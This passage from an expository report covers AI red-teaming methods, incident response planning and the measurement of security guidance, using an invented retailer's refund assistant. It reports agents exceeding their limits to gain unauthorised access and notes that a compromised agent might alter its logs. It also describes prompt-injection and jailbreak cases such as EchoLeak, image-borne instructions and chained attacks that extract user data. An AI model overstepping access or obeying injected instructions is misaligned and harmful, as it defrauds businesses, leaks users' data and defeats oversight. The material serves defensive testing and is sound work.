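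Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start with the harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They describe an attack in terms of the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that makes it possible, and the impact. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the retailer's problem, a scammer emails someone whose assistant summarises messages, and a hidden instruction in the email makes the assistant display a malicious link. The weakness is the assistant's confusion of instructions with data, and the impact depends on what the link does. Describing the refund email this way separates the weakness, which the retailer can't remove, from the impact, which its payment software can prevent.

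Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who cause failures by accident. For example, a customer who confuses two orders could get a refund on the wrong one, and a threat model limited to fraudsters would not cover this.

Huang leaves threat modelling to a separate method called MAESTRO. That is reasonable for the guide's main readers, who are experienced testers, but a small company that started with the guide would have many detailed tests and no basis for choosing among them.

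### Choosing attacks with MITRE ATLAS

Once a team knows which harms matter, it needs a list of ways to cause them. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It is a companion to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems.

Both catalogues distinguish tactics from techniques. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance or gaining access to a model. A technique is a method of completing that stage, with its own identifier. In ATLAS, for instance, prompt injection against a language model is AML.T0051, and access to a model through its programming interface is AML.T0040. Testers add the procedure, which is the exact steps that reproduce one attack.

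Shared identifiers let two teams recognise that they have found the same problem. Microsoft's testers use them whenever they can. In one operation, a model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image, and the team recorded this as AML.T0040 followed by AML.T0051. In another, testers found an outdated video-processing library that let an attacker reach a service's internal resources. That flaw has little to do with AI, so they used ATT&CK identifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues list role-play as a technique in a test that involved playing a distressed user, but give no identifier for it.

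OWASP's 2026 manual applies such catalogues to a particular system. According to NeuralTrust, testers map every point where someone can reach or influence the system, then mark which known threats apply at each point. Each match is a candidate test. In the retailer's system, prompt injection applies to the inbox and data poisoning to the document store. A customer who can only send email cannot reach the model's weights, so the team can leave out direct weight theft when testing for this attacker.

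The model's abilities further narrow the list of attacks worth testing. Larger models can often read instructions disguised in an encoding, but a small model may not understand them, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such attacks on small models a waste of time. They also recommend trying simple attacks first. Much academic work calculates damaging inputs from a model's internal numbers, which normally requires full access to the model, but real attackers rarely do this. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had evaded a phishing detector, in which the attackers relied on tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

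ATLAS has gaps, though their size is disputed. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judge that ATLAS covers AI security but not harmful content, multi-agent systems, or attacks across text, images and sound. Their comparison gives a full "yes" in all seven categories only to Cisco's own framework, so it is best read as a competitor's assessment.

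For agents, testers can add Huang's 12 categories. One, "checker-out-of-the-loop", covers whether a human or automatic check still works when an agent crosses a limit. This category applies to the retailer's approval screen. Another covers whether investigators can trace what an agent did. The retailer can skip the tests on physical equipment. This step gives the team a list of attack classes, each linked to a harm in the threat model.

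### Manual and automated testing

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides the attacks into three stages. In the first, an automated tool sends a large stock of known attack prompts, regardless of what the system is for. These tools produce many false positives, so specialists check the results by hand. In the second stage, the specialists take the methods that worked and adapt them to this system. They decide what output would cause harm further along and work back to an input that might produce it. In the third stage, they run the whole attack to see whether the harm occurs.

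For the retailer, the first stage might show that the model tends to accept emails whose senders claim a supervisor's authority. Only the third stage would show whether such an email leads the payment software to pay, so the retailer can't rely on the AI developer's tests alone, however good they are.

Microsoft's team automates much of this with PyRIT, its open-source testing software. PyRIT can rewrite a prompt in many ways, conduct attacks over several messages and score the replies. It can also repeat an attack to estimate how often it works. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to choose the targets and judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

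People are also better than automated tools at combining weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The testers wrote the injections by hand. A tool that sends stock prompts one at a time would probably have missed this attack, which depends on how the application's parts fit together.

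A third option is to give an AI agent the attacker's objective and let it devise the attacks. In 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute treated such agents as a supplement to experts. It noted that they sometimes find attack routes that experts overlook but need skilled users to direct them.

Throughout the tests, the team logs its inputs and the system's responses. Afterwards, the organisation closes the temporary accounts and restores any defences it relaxed. This cleanup is easy to forget, and a fraudster could use a forgotten test account with refund rights to issue refunds.

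### Scoring and reporting

Testers then have to turn the logs into findings. The same email can fail today and work tomorrow, so the Japan AI Safety Institute tells teams to define success and set the number of repetitions for each attack. OWASP adds that if a model is right a little over 90% of the time, some failures happen without any attacker, and testers have to tell these apart from successful attacks. The retailer could do this by sending the same complaint with and without the hidden paragraph and comparing how often each version leads to a refund.

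OWASP's 2026 manual includes measures such as attack success rate and false-alarm rate, and rates the severity of each finding on a common scale. An online summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* includes measures of the defenders' performance, such as the time they take to contain a weakness and the number of malicious actions they never notice.

The Japanese procedure produces two reports. The testers write the first, which covers the test conditions, the routes they tried and the list of scenarios. For every successful attack, they add the input, the response, why they counted it as a success, and whether the system's operators noticed. The managers responsible for the system then write the second, on the likelihood of each attack and its cost to the business. Urgent flaws are reported immediately to the people who can fix them, without waiting for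 either document.

High-risk scenarios that the team decided not to run also belong in the report, since a reader could otherwise assume that the system is safe from any attack the report doesn't mention. The finished report contains working attacks, so the organisation has to keep it confidential.

### Repair and retest

The managers use the final report to write an improvement plan. They can combine an emergency measure, such as switching off the refund tool, with a slower, more fundamental one. At Microsoft, too, the red team only finds problems, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

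The Japanese procedure is weakest in how it checks repairs. The red team disbands once management approves the improvement plan, which may be before anyone makes the repairs. The follow-up can consist of checking settings or reviewing documents, with new attacks only "if necessary". The people most likely to find a way around a repair may therefore never see it, although their records allow someone else to repeat the original attacks.

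The 2026 manual handles this better. Each confirmed attack becomes a regression test, which runs automatically when developers change the software, and the monitoring staff get a matching detection rule. But these tests catch only attacks that someone has already found, and a fraudster can reword an email in minutes. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models.

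### A plan for the email assistant

A plan for testing the redesigned assistant could fit on one page. The quantities here are invented but realistic for a medium-sized retailer.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A dishonest customer with an ordinary account and a real order, but no stolen passwords and no help from staff |
| Goal | Get a refund for a delivered parcel, or read another customer's order |
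| Access | Email only, sent to a copy of the system with fictional customers and a test payment account; testers may read the system prompt and the list of tools |
| Budget | Two testers for ten working days; 20 attack methods, each sent 150 times; staff review 60 proposed refunds, some of them genuine |
| Success | The test account pays for a delivered order, whether the software or a deceived employee approved it, or a reply contains another customer's data |
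| Stopping rule | Stop at once if a test email reaches a real customer or the live payment system, or if a real attack begins; otherwise continue until the budget runs out, even after a success |

If an attack works 2% of the time, sending each email 150 times gives a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The testers are allowed to read the system prompt, which customers normally can't, because they have only ten days and a real fraudster has months to experiment.

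The testers judge success from the payment records rather than from what the assistant writes. If the assistant tells a customer that a supervisor has approved the refund but no money moves, they record a lesser finding. The test includes the staff review because the approval screen is one of the retailer's safeguards, and a persuasive email might get past a tired employee even if the software works correctly.

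The testers keep testing after an attack succeeds because the first flaw they find may not be the worst. If any attack succeeds, the retailer postpones the launch. After the repair, the testers send the same email another 150 times and spend a day trying to get around the fix.

### One name for many activities

Two companies that both say they have red-teamed a product may have done very different things. OWASP uses the term for finding gaps in safety, security, trust and performance, including offensive language and factual errors as well as break-ins. Microsoft's team has tested whether an image generator gives secretaries and bosses stereotypical genders, which involves no attacker. Huang focuses on the security of agents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) uses the phrase "time-bound evaluation of risks", which could describe almost any time-limited audit. Gekker and colleagues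 include attempts to steal a laboratory's model weights, by entering the building if necessary.

A broad definition of red-teaming makes some sense, since the same testers and tools can often look for several kinds of failure. But with that definition, a customer who hears that a product has passed red-teaming can't tell whether anyone tried to steal money through it. OWASP recognises the risk of confusion and advises everyone involved to agree on the scope first.

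Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, in which testers run a fixed set of questions to compare models. Red teaming takes more human effort and can uncover harms that no existing benchmark measures. By that standard, a company that only runs a tool's stock prompts is doing something closer to benchmarking than to red teaming.

Reports often leave out how much effort the testers made. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases, but they give the number of attempts only for the image generator (50 for each prompt) and don't give the hours spent on any of them. These omissions are forgivable in short illustrations but would be serious in a report that a company shows its customers, because "no successful attacks" could follow an afternoon's work or three months of it. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks for dates and scenarios in the testers' report, but its list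 of contents doesn't include working hours or the number of attempts per attack. The institute warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in the exercise failed, because the testers' time and resources are limited.

### Specifications matched to the attacker

Gekker and colleagues argue that organisations often give red teams too few resources, forbid realistic attacks and have no way to make anyone repair what the team finds. A laboratory can then commission a weak test and be falsely reassured by the result. To fix part of these problems, Gekker and colleagues propose specifications that vary with the attacker a test is meant to imitate.

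The specifications would cover three levels of attacker. OC3 means persistent groups that don't work for a state, OC4 means leading institutions with strong hacking abilities, and OC5 means states with very large resources. For each level, a specification would set the length of the engagement and the red team's size, expertise, starting access and permitted malware. "Red-teamed at OC3" would then mean roughly the same thing at different laboratories, and a company could not claim it after a few days of automated prompts.

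Commercial firms can generally imitate the first two levels, at a price, but none can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. To make up for this, Gekker and colleagues propose letting the red team start with advantages that a state might obtain for itself, such as an employee's credentials, physical access to the site, detailed knowledge of the system, and the network access an attacker would gain from a flaw nobody else knows about. This seems a sensible substitute because it skips the stages that an ordinary team can't reproduce and tests whether the laboratory can still detect and contain the intruder.

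Repairs would also have deadlines, for example two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for high-priority ones, and would be followed by a retest. A specification could also define when a finding needs a redesign instead of a patch, and how to handle a weakness the team noticed but could not exploit. Company policy or regulation would still have to enforce the deadlines.

Coverage is harder to specify than effort. A well-paid team can spend a year on the attacks it knows best, so Gekker and colleagues want successive exercises to use different strategies and to reward thorough searching. They acknowledge that laboratories may reject rules that are too rigid. Some of these researchers disclosed a relevant conflict of interest, but their criticism of vague, underfunded tests is sound regardless.

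The retailer can easily follow the same principle by reporting who the simulated attacker was, how much effort the testers made and what they left out, along with the result. For example, it might report that two testers spent ten days posing as a dishonest customer who could see the system prompt, and sent 3,000 emails without obtaining a refund. It would add that they did not test attacks by employees or through the AI developer.

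## What incident response plans for AI systems contain

Even if the retailer's testers send 3,000 emails without getting a refund, a customer could later get one with a trick they never tried. An incident response plan prepares the staff to handle such a failure. Most plans for AI systems adapt general guidance on computer security incidents, especially Special Publication 800-61 from NIST, the US standards institute. The third revision is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

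### The general model

The previous version, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were fairly rare then, and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two. It made sense to review each incident at the end and then prepare for the next one. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and an organisation that waits until the end to apply what it has learned may suffer the same attack again in the meantime.

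Revision 3 replaces the cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risks. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the continuous work of setting policy, understanding risks and maintaining safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Staff make improvements as soon as they learn a lesson from any of the six. If the retailer's analyst discovers on the first morning that a log lacks a field, a programmer can add it that afternoon.

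Most of the publication is a table that rates the framework's outcomes by their importance to incident response and adds recommendations to many of them. Nelson and colleagues give few instructions on method because methods change too often and differ too much between organisations for a fixed document to cover. They leave the details to each organisation's procedures and suggest playbooks as a convenient format.

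Some recommendations belong in any incident response plan. An organisation writes down in advance who may shut a system down and what counts as an incident, so that staff can declare one without debate. It ranks open incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected system, rather than simply in order of arrival. Responders also search systems that nobody has reported as affected, because a superficial search can miss an attacker who is still active elsewhere. They check that a backup is clean before restoring from it.

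Containment stops an incident from spreading, while eradication removes threats such as malware and the weaknesses that let the attacker in. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure should last, for example hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. A time limit is useful for AI systems, where a hastily written filter might otherwise stay in place for years and block genuine customers.

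### What changes when the target is an AI system

Investigators often can't reproduce a failure, because a model's outputs vary between runs. The AI developer may also have replaced the model since the failure, or an employee may have edited the system prompt. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry group's guide, therefore treats the model's raw output as essential evidence. For example, if a retailer keeps only the email used to attack its AI assistant, it can estimate how often the attack works but can't establish what the assistant did that day.

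The harmful input may also be ordinary text. Security staff usually look for technical traces called indicators of compromise, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) adds prompts to these indicators, so investigators have to study people's wording as well as network traffic. Wording is a weaker clue than a fingerprint, because an attacker can rephrase a prompt without changing its effect. Network monitoring may not help much either. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that when an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal another user's data, the exchange looks like any other successful request.

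An attack on an AI system may leave few visible signs, as EchoLeak shows, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to OWASP, an attacker could send an email whose instructions seemed to address the human recipient, so the prompt-injection filter let it through. When Copilot processed the email, it could leak confidential data through a link, even if the user clicked on nothing. Microsoft has patched the flaw, and attackers did not use it to compromise any customers.

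Repairs differ too, and the Coalition for Secure AI matches them to the part of the system that the attack has damaged. Staff might remove poisoned data and rebuild the search index, return to an earlier version of the model, retrain it, or change the prompts and controls around it. The retailer can't retrain a rented model, but it can ask the AI developer for an earlier version. That helps if a recent change caused the problem, though the earlier version may follow forged instructions just as readily. The fastest repair the retailer can make itself is to withdraw the credentials that let the assistant use a tool.

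Complete eradication may be impossible. Nelson and colleagues expect responders to identify and mitigate every vulnerability the attacker exploited, but David C of the NCSC doubts that anyone can eliminate prompt injection. The retailer can realistically aim to close the route from the injected text to the payment and to record that the model itself remains vulnerable.

### What counts as an AI incident

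Nelson and colleagues define a cybersecurity incident as US law does. It is an event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or one that violates or threatens to violate the law or security rules. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with companies and other partners, adapted the first half of this definition to AI systems and the systems they enable. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) uses the JCDC's version as a working definition of an attack on AI.

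Other definitions start from harm and do not require an attacker. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts an event as an incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to specific harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. OWASP prefers the OECD's approach but extends its own definition to outcomes that only raise a risk. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident as behaviour that unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate.

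On a plain reading, these definitions treat three cases differently: the refund email from the retailer's threat model, EchoLeak, and an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

| Definition | Refund email succeeds | EchoLeak | Air Canada's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC | Yes | Probably not, as nobody attacked a customer | No |
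| OECD | Yes | No, as it caused no harm | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Perhaps, as a near miss | Yes |
| OWASP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Only if the loss exceeds what the retailer tolerates | Perhaps | Probably |

The choice of definition affects whom the retailer calls and when. Under a narrow definition, the security team could decide that a false promise to a customer is not its responsibility, while under a broad one the team could be sent every wrong answer the assistant gives. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) distinguishes cases in which AI is attacked, is misused or breaks, and a company could use these as categories within a single plan.

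Staff often can't classify an incident at the start. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that many AI incidents first appear as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and only analysis reveals the AI's involvement. The retailer would do better with a concrete trigger, such as any refund issued for a delivered parcel without an employee's approval. A clerk who finds one can report it without knowing whether a prompt injection, a programming error or a dishonest colleague caused it.

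### Playbooks and roles

The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance covers language models, systems that retrieve documents, and agents. Its workflow follows NIST's 2012 phases, but it also maps the work to NIST's six newer functions. The Japan AI Safety Institute also uses the 2012 phases, but attributes them to Revision 3. Keeping the old phases does little harm, since Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever model suits them. Phases in a fixed order are probably easier to follow in an emergency than six overlapping functions.

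Containment in the Coalition's framework depends on how the system works. Responders can tighten the filters on a simple chatbot, reset the stored memory of a system with memory, and quarantine suspect sources for a system that retrieves documents. With an agent, they disable tools and restrict permissions. The Coalition wants them to copy the evidence first, because a reset could erase the text that caused the incident.

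In a sample table of roles, an incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident and taking the model offline, while an AI engineer does the technical work. Communications staff write the public statements, and the legal department is accountable for them. A small retailer could give one person several of these roles, but the commander needs a deputy because incidents can start at night.

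The framework includes six sample playbooks in CACAO, a format that lets security software carry out some steps automatically. The one for prompt injection works as follows:

1. Software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns.
2. If it finds nothing, the playbook ends.
3. If it finds an injection in a user's message, it suspends the session and alerts a person. It filters a retrieved document more strictly, and takes an agent with a corrupted configuration offline.
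4. It alerts the security team and logs the incident.

The sample playbook is a reasonable start, but it would fail the retailer in the most likely case, an email that uses new wording. The scan would find nothing and the playbook would end, even if money had already gone out. Staff can't start the playbook from an effect, such as a strange refund, and it has no step for reversing what the assistant has done. It also uses a type of step that is not on the Coalition's own list of CACAO steps, so a company would probably have to rewrite it before software could run it.

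OWASP wrote its guide for security staff who lack deep knowledge of generative AI. It separately covers attacks on a company's own AI system, on its supply chain and on an outside model provider. The guidance on providers matters to the retailer because it could suffer from an attack on its provider without seeing anything wrong on its own servers. OWASP also suggests questions to address in a plan, including whether the company can reach an AI specialist at short notice.

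OWASP lists signs of AI compromise and of conventional compromise for each layer of a system, to help staff decide what kind of incident they face. The lists overlap on some signs, such as a model file that no longer matches its hash, because the attacker may have wanted to plant a backdoor or may only have broken into the server. Responders therefore have to investigate both possibilities.

### Observability and controllability

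The Japan AI Safety Institute's AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) is a conceptual framework that approaches incident response through the design of the AI system, using two criteria. Observability is how well staff can follow a system's data, internal state and grounds for decisions while it runs. Controllability is how well they can limit the harm from its behaviour, preferably by stopping one part and leaving the rest in service.

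| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe it** | They contain the problem quickly and narrowly | They see the problem but cannot intervene |
| **Staff cannot observe it** | They shut down more than necessary | Nobody manages the problem |

One of the institute's invented scenarios could have happened to the retailer. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and its call-centre AI assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. The news spreads on social media, and returned goods overwhelm the warehouse. The developer of the model and the firm that adapted it both report that everything is normal. The company cannot find the cause and stops using AI for a while. In the version with a better outcome, monitoring detects the change to the list and the system switches to a backup copy.

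By these criteria, the retailer's first design did badly because three tools shared one database account, so staff could hardly stop one without stopping the others. The redesign lets them switch off refunds alone. Its observability is good for emails and tool calls, which the logs record, but poor for the rented model, because the retailer can't see inside it. The emails and tool calls matter more for this fraud because they include the payment.

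The AI-IRS concept has weaknesses. The institute describes AI as updating itself during operation, but a rented model generally doesn't learn from a customer's emails. The retrieved documents and the version the developer supplies do change, and the retailer can record both. The institute also proposes an "AI as an Incident Judge" that infers the cause and chooses what to contain. If the judge is a language model, the attacker's text might mislead it too. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations, and suggests running them in isolation. The retailer could let such a tool summarise logs but have a person decide what to contain.

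### Evidence to keep and to share

All these documents depend on evidence that the organisation started collecting before the incident. They differ in how much they ask for.

| Document | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Data and metadata about the incident, plus a protected record of what investigators found and did |
| Coalition for Secure AI | System and user prompts, raw outputs, model version and settings, retrieved documents, tool calls, and logs of connected systems |
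| OWASP | The content and phrasing of prompts, together with system logs and network traffic |
| AI Safety Institute | Training history, origin of components, data consulted, steps in the system's decisions, outside calls, and changes to memory |

Nelson and colleagues ask organisations to protect evidence against tampering and to record where it came from. Formal chain-of-custody procedures, which document everyone who handles an item, aren't always necessary because most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution. The retailer should use them for a fraud by a known customer, because that might lead to one. OWASP's *Input threats* also lists request rates and the signals that triggered an alert as useful records.

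Incident records for agents need to be fuller because harm can build up over many steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses the views of 23 experts to derive 17 items that a security report on an agent may need. Several items are paired to record both what the design allowed and what happened, such as the tools available and the tools used, or the autonomy intended and the autonomy exercised. If the retailer's design requires staff approval for certain refunds, a report also needs to show whether staff read the approval screen or approved requests too quickly to have read it.

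The list includes the full chain of delegation (which person or agent passed the task to which) and the identity the agent used for each tool call. It also includes authentication tokens, the digital keys that give access to tools. Storing working keys would make the log a target for thieves, so storing an identifier for each key would be safer.

Keeping all records is expensive and conflicts with privacy law, which generally requires companies to limit the personal data they hold. The Coalition for Secure AI advises setting retention periods when designing the system. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six-month minimum for logs in the EU's AI Act may be too short to catch a compromise that an attacker planted gradually.

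The JCDC's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook grew out of tabletop exercises. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), it guides AI providers, developers and adopters on voluntarily sharing information with CISA and its partners. It also identifies kinds of information that operators of critical infrastructure can act on. A company can share only what it has kept, so the playbook is most useful when choosing what to log. The retailer's losses would be of little interest to a national agency, but a new way of manipulating a widely used model might be of interest.

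### From an odd refund to the lessons learned

The following incident is invented. The redesigned assistant has been running for two months. The payment software checks the courier's record before it pays, but it looks up the tracking number that the assistant supplies instead of the one stored with the order. The red team missed this. A customer whose parcel went missing in the spring still has its tracking number. He orders a coat, receives it, and writes that it never came, giving the old number as a "corrected" one. The assistant passes that number to the payment software, the courier's record lists that parcel as lost, and the software pays him $180.

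| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:10 | Finance clerk | Finds the refund while comparing a weekly sample with the courier's records, and reports it |
| 09:30 | Security analyst | Confirms that the coat arrived and nobody approved the refund, then calls the incident lead |
| 09:40 | Incident lead | Declares an incident and orders the refund tool's credential withdrawn; staff start handling refunds by hand |
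| 10:00 to 12:00 | Analyst and programmer | Copy the evidence, compute hashes and note who took each copy |
| 12:00 to 15:00 | Analyst | Finds seven such refunds in 19 days, from four accounts, worth $1,130 |
| 15:00 | Legal adviser and customer service manager | Check for exposed personal data and any legal reporting deadlines; warn customers that refunds will take longer |
| Day 2 | Programmer | Makes the payment software take the tracking number from the order |
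| Day 3 | Testers | Attack the repaired system |
| Day 4 | Incident lead | Restores the tool with a new credential; staff approve every refund for a week |
| Day 11 | Incident lead | Finds no further mismatches and declares recovery complete |
| Day 18 | Everyone involved | Review the incident |

The incident lead stops the refunds before anyone copies the evidence, reversing the Coalition's sequence. This makes sense here because withdrawing a credential leaves the logs intact, and every hour of delay could mean losing another coat. If the response had involved clearing the assistant's memory or document store, the evidence would have had to be copied first. The assistant continues to answer questions about orders in the meantime.

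The evidence includes the original email, the complete text the model received, its output, the versions of the model and system prompt, every tool call with its contents, and the courier's reply. The tool calls are the most useful. When the analyst searches for the email's wording, she finds only two of the seven frauds, because the other emails phrase the request differently. She finds all seven by searching the refund requests for repeated tracking numbers.

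She also sends the first email to a test copy of the assistant 50 times, and the attack works nine times (18%). This measures how often the attack works now. She can see what the assistant did on the day of the attack from its saved output.

The programmer repairs the payment software instead of trying to teach the model to distrust corrected numbers, which makes the repair easy to test. The testers send mismatched numbers straight to the payment software, which should refuse every one because no language model is involved. They then send the original email through the complete system 150 times and spend the afternoon looking for other values that the software accepts from the assistant without checking.

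The retailer also sends the email to the AI developer, without the customer's personal details, but doesn't wait for an answer. The developer may use the email to improve a later model. The retailer asks its legal adviser whether to reclaim the money or go to the police.

The Coalition recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, focused on the system's failings rather than on blame. In its review, the retailer finds that the weekly sample was too small to catch the first six refunds. It replaces the sample with an automatic comparison of all refunds against the courier's records, and gives the programmer two weeks to make the change. The analyst may now withdraw the refund credential herself, which would have saved only ten minutes in this incident but could save a whole night in another. The retailer also adds the email to its regression tests and customers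 who supply false tracking numbers to its threat model.

### Gaps in the guidance

In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. The US government's AI Action Plan had asked NIST to help bring AI into the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams. Raunak and Cihon asked the participants whether the existing guidance is sufficient and whether incidents involving AI differ from other incidents. NIST was still working out the scope of the problem more than a year after it published Revision 3.

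Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incidents. The first is attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection or data poisoning. The second is harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of an AI system whose security was not compromised. NIST plans work on both, including updated incident response practices for attacks on AI. The second category is the larger gap because it ranges from a criminal using a model to help build a weapon to a chatbot encouraging self-harm, and security teams have little experience with either. The workshop also had a panel on who is responsible for what when agents are involved.

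Some incidents fall into both categories. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent cases in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The system's owner has suffered a break-in, while the AI developer has a malfunction to investigate. Each needs the other's logs, and a plan that covers only one category may not tell staff to ask for them.

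Pustozerova and colleagues find that no standard exists for security incident reports on attacks against agents. They propose a preliminary list of items to report but leave open which should be compulsory. Nobody has established how long before and after an incident the logs need to cover, or how to store so much data cheaply and protect it from tampering. In a system of several agents, a vulnerability may arise only from how the agents interact, even if each works as intended.

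Incident reports create risks of their own. A compromised agent might alter its logs, and an attacker who knows what a report includes can design an attack that leaves no trace in it. An attacker might also target a company because it must report incidents, hoping the report will reveal its secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company stores from the part it discloses, though they consider what to disclose an open question. In the retailer's case, the AI developer needs the text of the fraudulent email and the resulting tool call, but not the customers' names or the payment records.

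## How a recommendation is turned into a measurement

The retailer has now followed a lot of guidance, and an insurer might ask it to prove this. Some provisions take a minute to check, but others are worded so loosely that nobody could say whether the retailer meets them.

### Actions and outcomes

In *Best Practices for IoT Security*, Bellman and van Oorschot (2020) examine this problem in security advice for the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning network-connected products such as light bulbs and door locks. They separate outcomes from actions. An outcome is a goal, such as storing users' passwords securely, and an action is a technical means of reaching it, such as running the passwords through an approved hashing algorithm. They also divide outcomes into specific and vague ones. "No default passwords" is specific because a manufacturer knows roughly what to change. "Validate input data"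 is vague because the reader has to work out which data to check and what to check for.

In *Security Best Practices*, Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot (2022) sorted 1,013 pieces of IoT advice that the British government had collected from 69 documents. They called an item actionable if its intended readers could carry it out as a known, unambiguous series of steps. In small early trials, two coders assigned categories directly and agreed on only 30–40% of the items. The team then built a tree of yes/no questions, such as whether the item describes or implies steps to take. With the tree, average agreement rose to 73% in a final trial of 20 items, when some neighbouring categories were counted as agreement. One coder then sorted the whole set.

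Of the items, 320 (32%) were actionable. The coder marked another 259 as not useful, often because one item covered several topics. The preliminary 2020 study had classed 91% of almost the same items as outcomes rather than practices. In both studies, most of the advice gave a manufacturer no steps to follow, but the exact share depends heavily on how the researchers sort the advice.

Advice can be verifiable without being actionable. Barrera and colleagues give the example of removing a previous owner's personal data from a device. The advice gives no method, but a tester can check whether the memory set aside for personal data contains only zeros. Conversely, an instruction to add at least 32 random bits to each password before hashing it is precise, but someone who sees only the hash can't tell whether the programmer followed it. An insurer would care mainly about whether it can verify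 the result.

### What could verify ETSI's provisions

ETSI's AI standard contains provisions of every kind.

| Provision | What it asks for | What could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers release hashes of the model components they share | A yes/no check: compute the file's hash and compare |
| 5.2.2-4 | Publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities | A yes/no check that the policy exists, plus a judgement on its clarity |
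| 5.2.2-5 | Create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan | Dated records of the plans, tests and revisions |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Ensure that a known good state can be restored (recommended) | A trial restoration |
| 5.1.2-6 | Grant only the permissions the system needs | A list of permissions, plus a judgement on which are necessary |
| 5.1.2-2 | Ensure that systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Nothing, until someone defines a test |

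The records for provision 5.2.2-5 can show that someone tested the incident plan, but not that the plan would work. ETSI doesn't specify how often or how thoroughly to test it, so a 20-minute conversation could count as a test.

Provision 5.1.2-2 is a vague outcome in Bellman and van Oorschot's sense because ETSI does not define "withstand". A companion specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess systems against the standard, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. A retailer that wants to know whether it meets this provision has to define its own test.

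### From a provision to a test

This takes six decisions.

| Decision | The retailer's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | A customer can't get a refund for a delivered parcel by writing to the assistant |
| Threat model | A dishonest customer with an ordinary account, who can only send email |
| Test | Send the refund email 300 times to a copy of the system with a test payment account |
| Metric | The share of emails after which the test account pays |
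| Threshold | No payments in 300 emails |
| Retest date | In three months, or sooner if the model, system prompt or tools change |

The claim is testable because it is much narrower than the provision. A single refund for a delivered coat would disprove it, whereas no single event would disprove that a system "withstands attacks". But the retailer needs several such claims, because passing a refund test doesn't show whether a customer can read a stranger's orders.

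The retailer should set the threshold before it sees any results, because it is easy to call a disappointing number acceptable afterwards. The threshold should also depend on how much harm a failure would do, since the retailer might tolerate an occasional stolen coat but not an occasional leak of its customers' addresses.

Each result needs a retest date because it applies to one version of the system. ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a method for automated, ongoing assessment of systems that change between audits.

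### What 300 emails can show

Suppose the retailer runs this test on both versions of its assistant. The original version pays six times in 300 attempts, an attack success rate of 2%. Another 300 emails might produce three payments or ten, so the retailer needs a range as well as a single figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of attempts, its limits are:

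(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Six successes in 300 attempts give limits of about 0.9% and 4.3%, so the true rate could plausibly be less than half the observed 2% or more than twice as high. A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the system perfectly secure.

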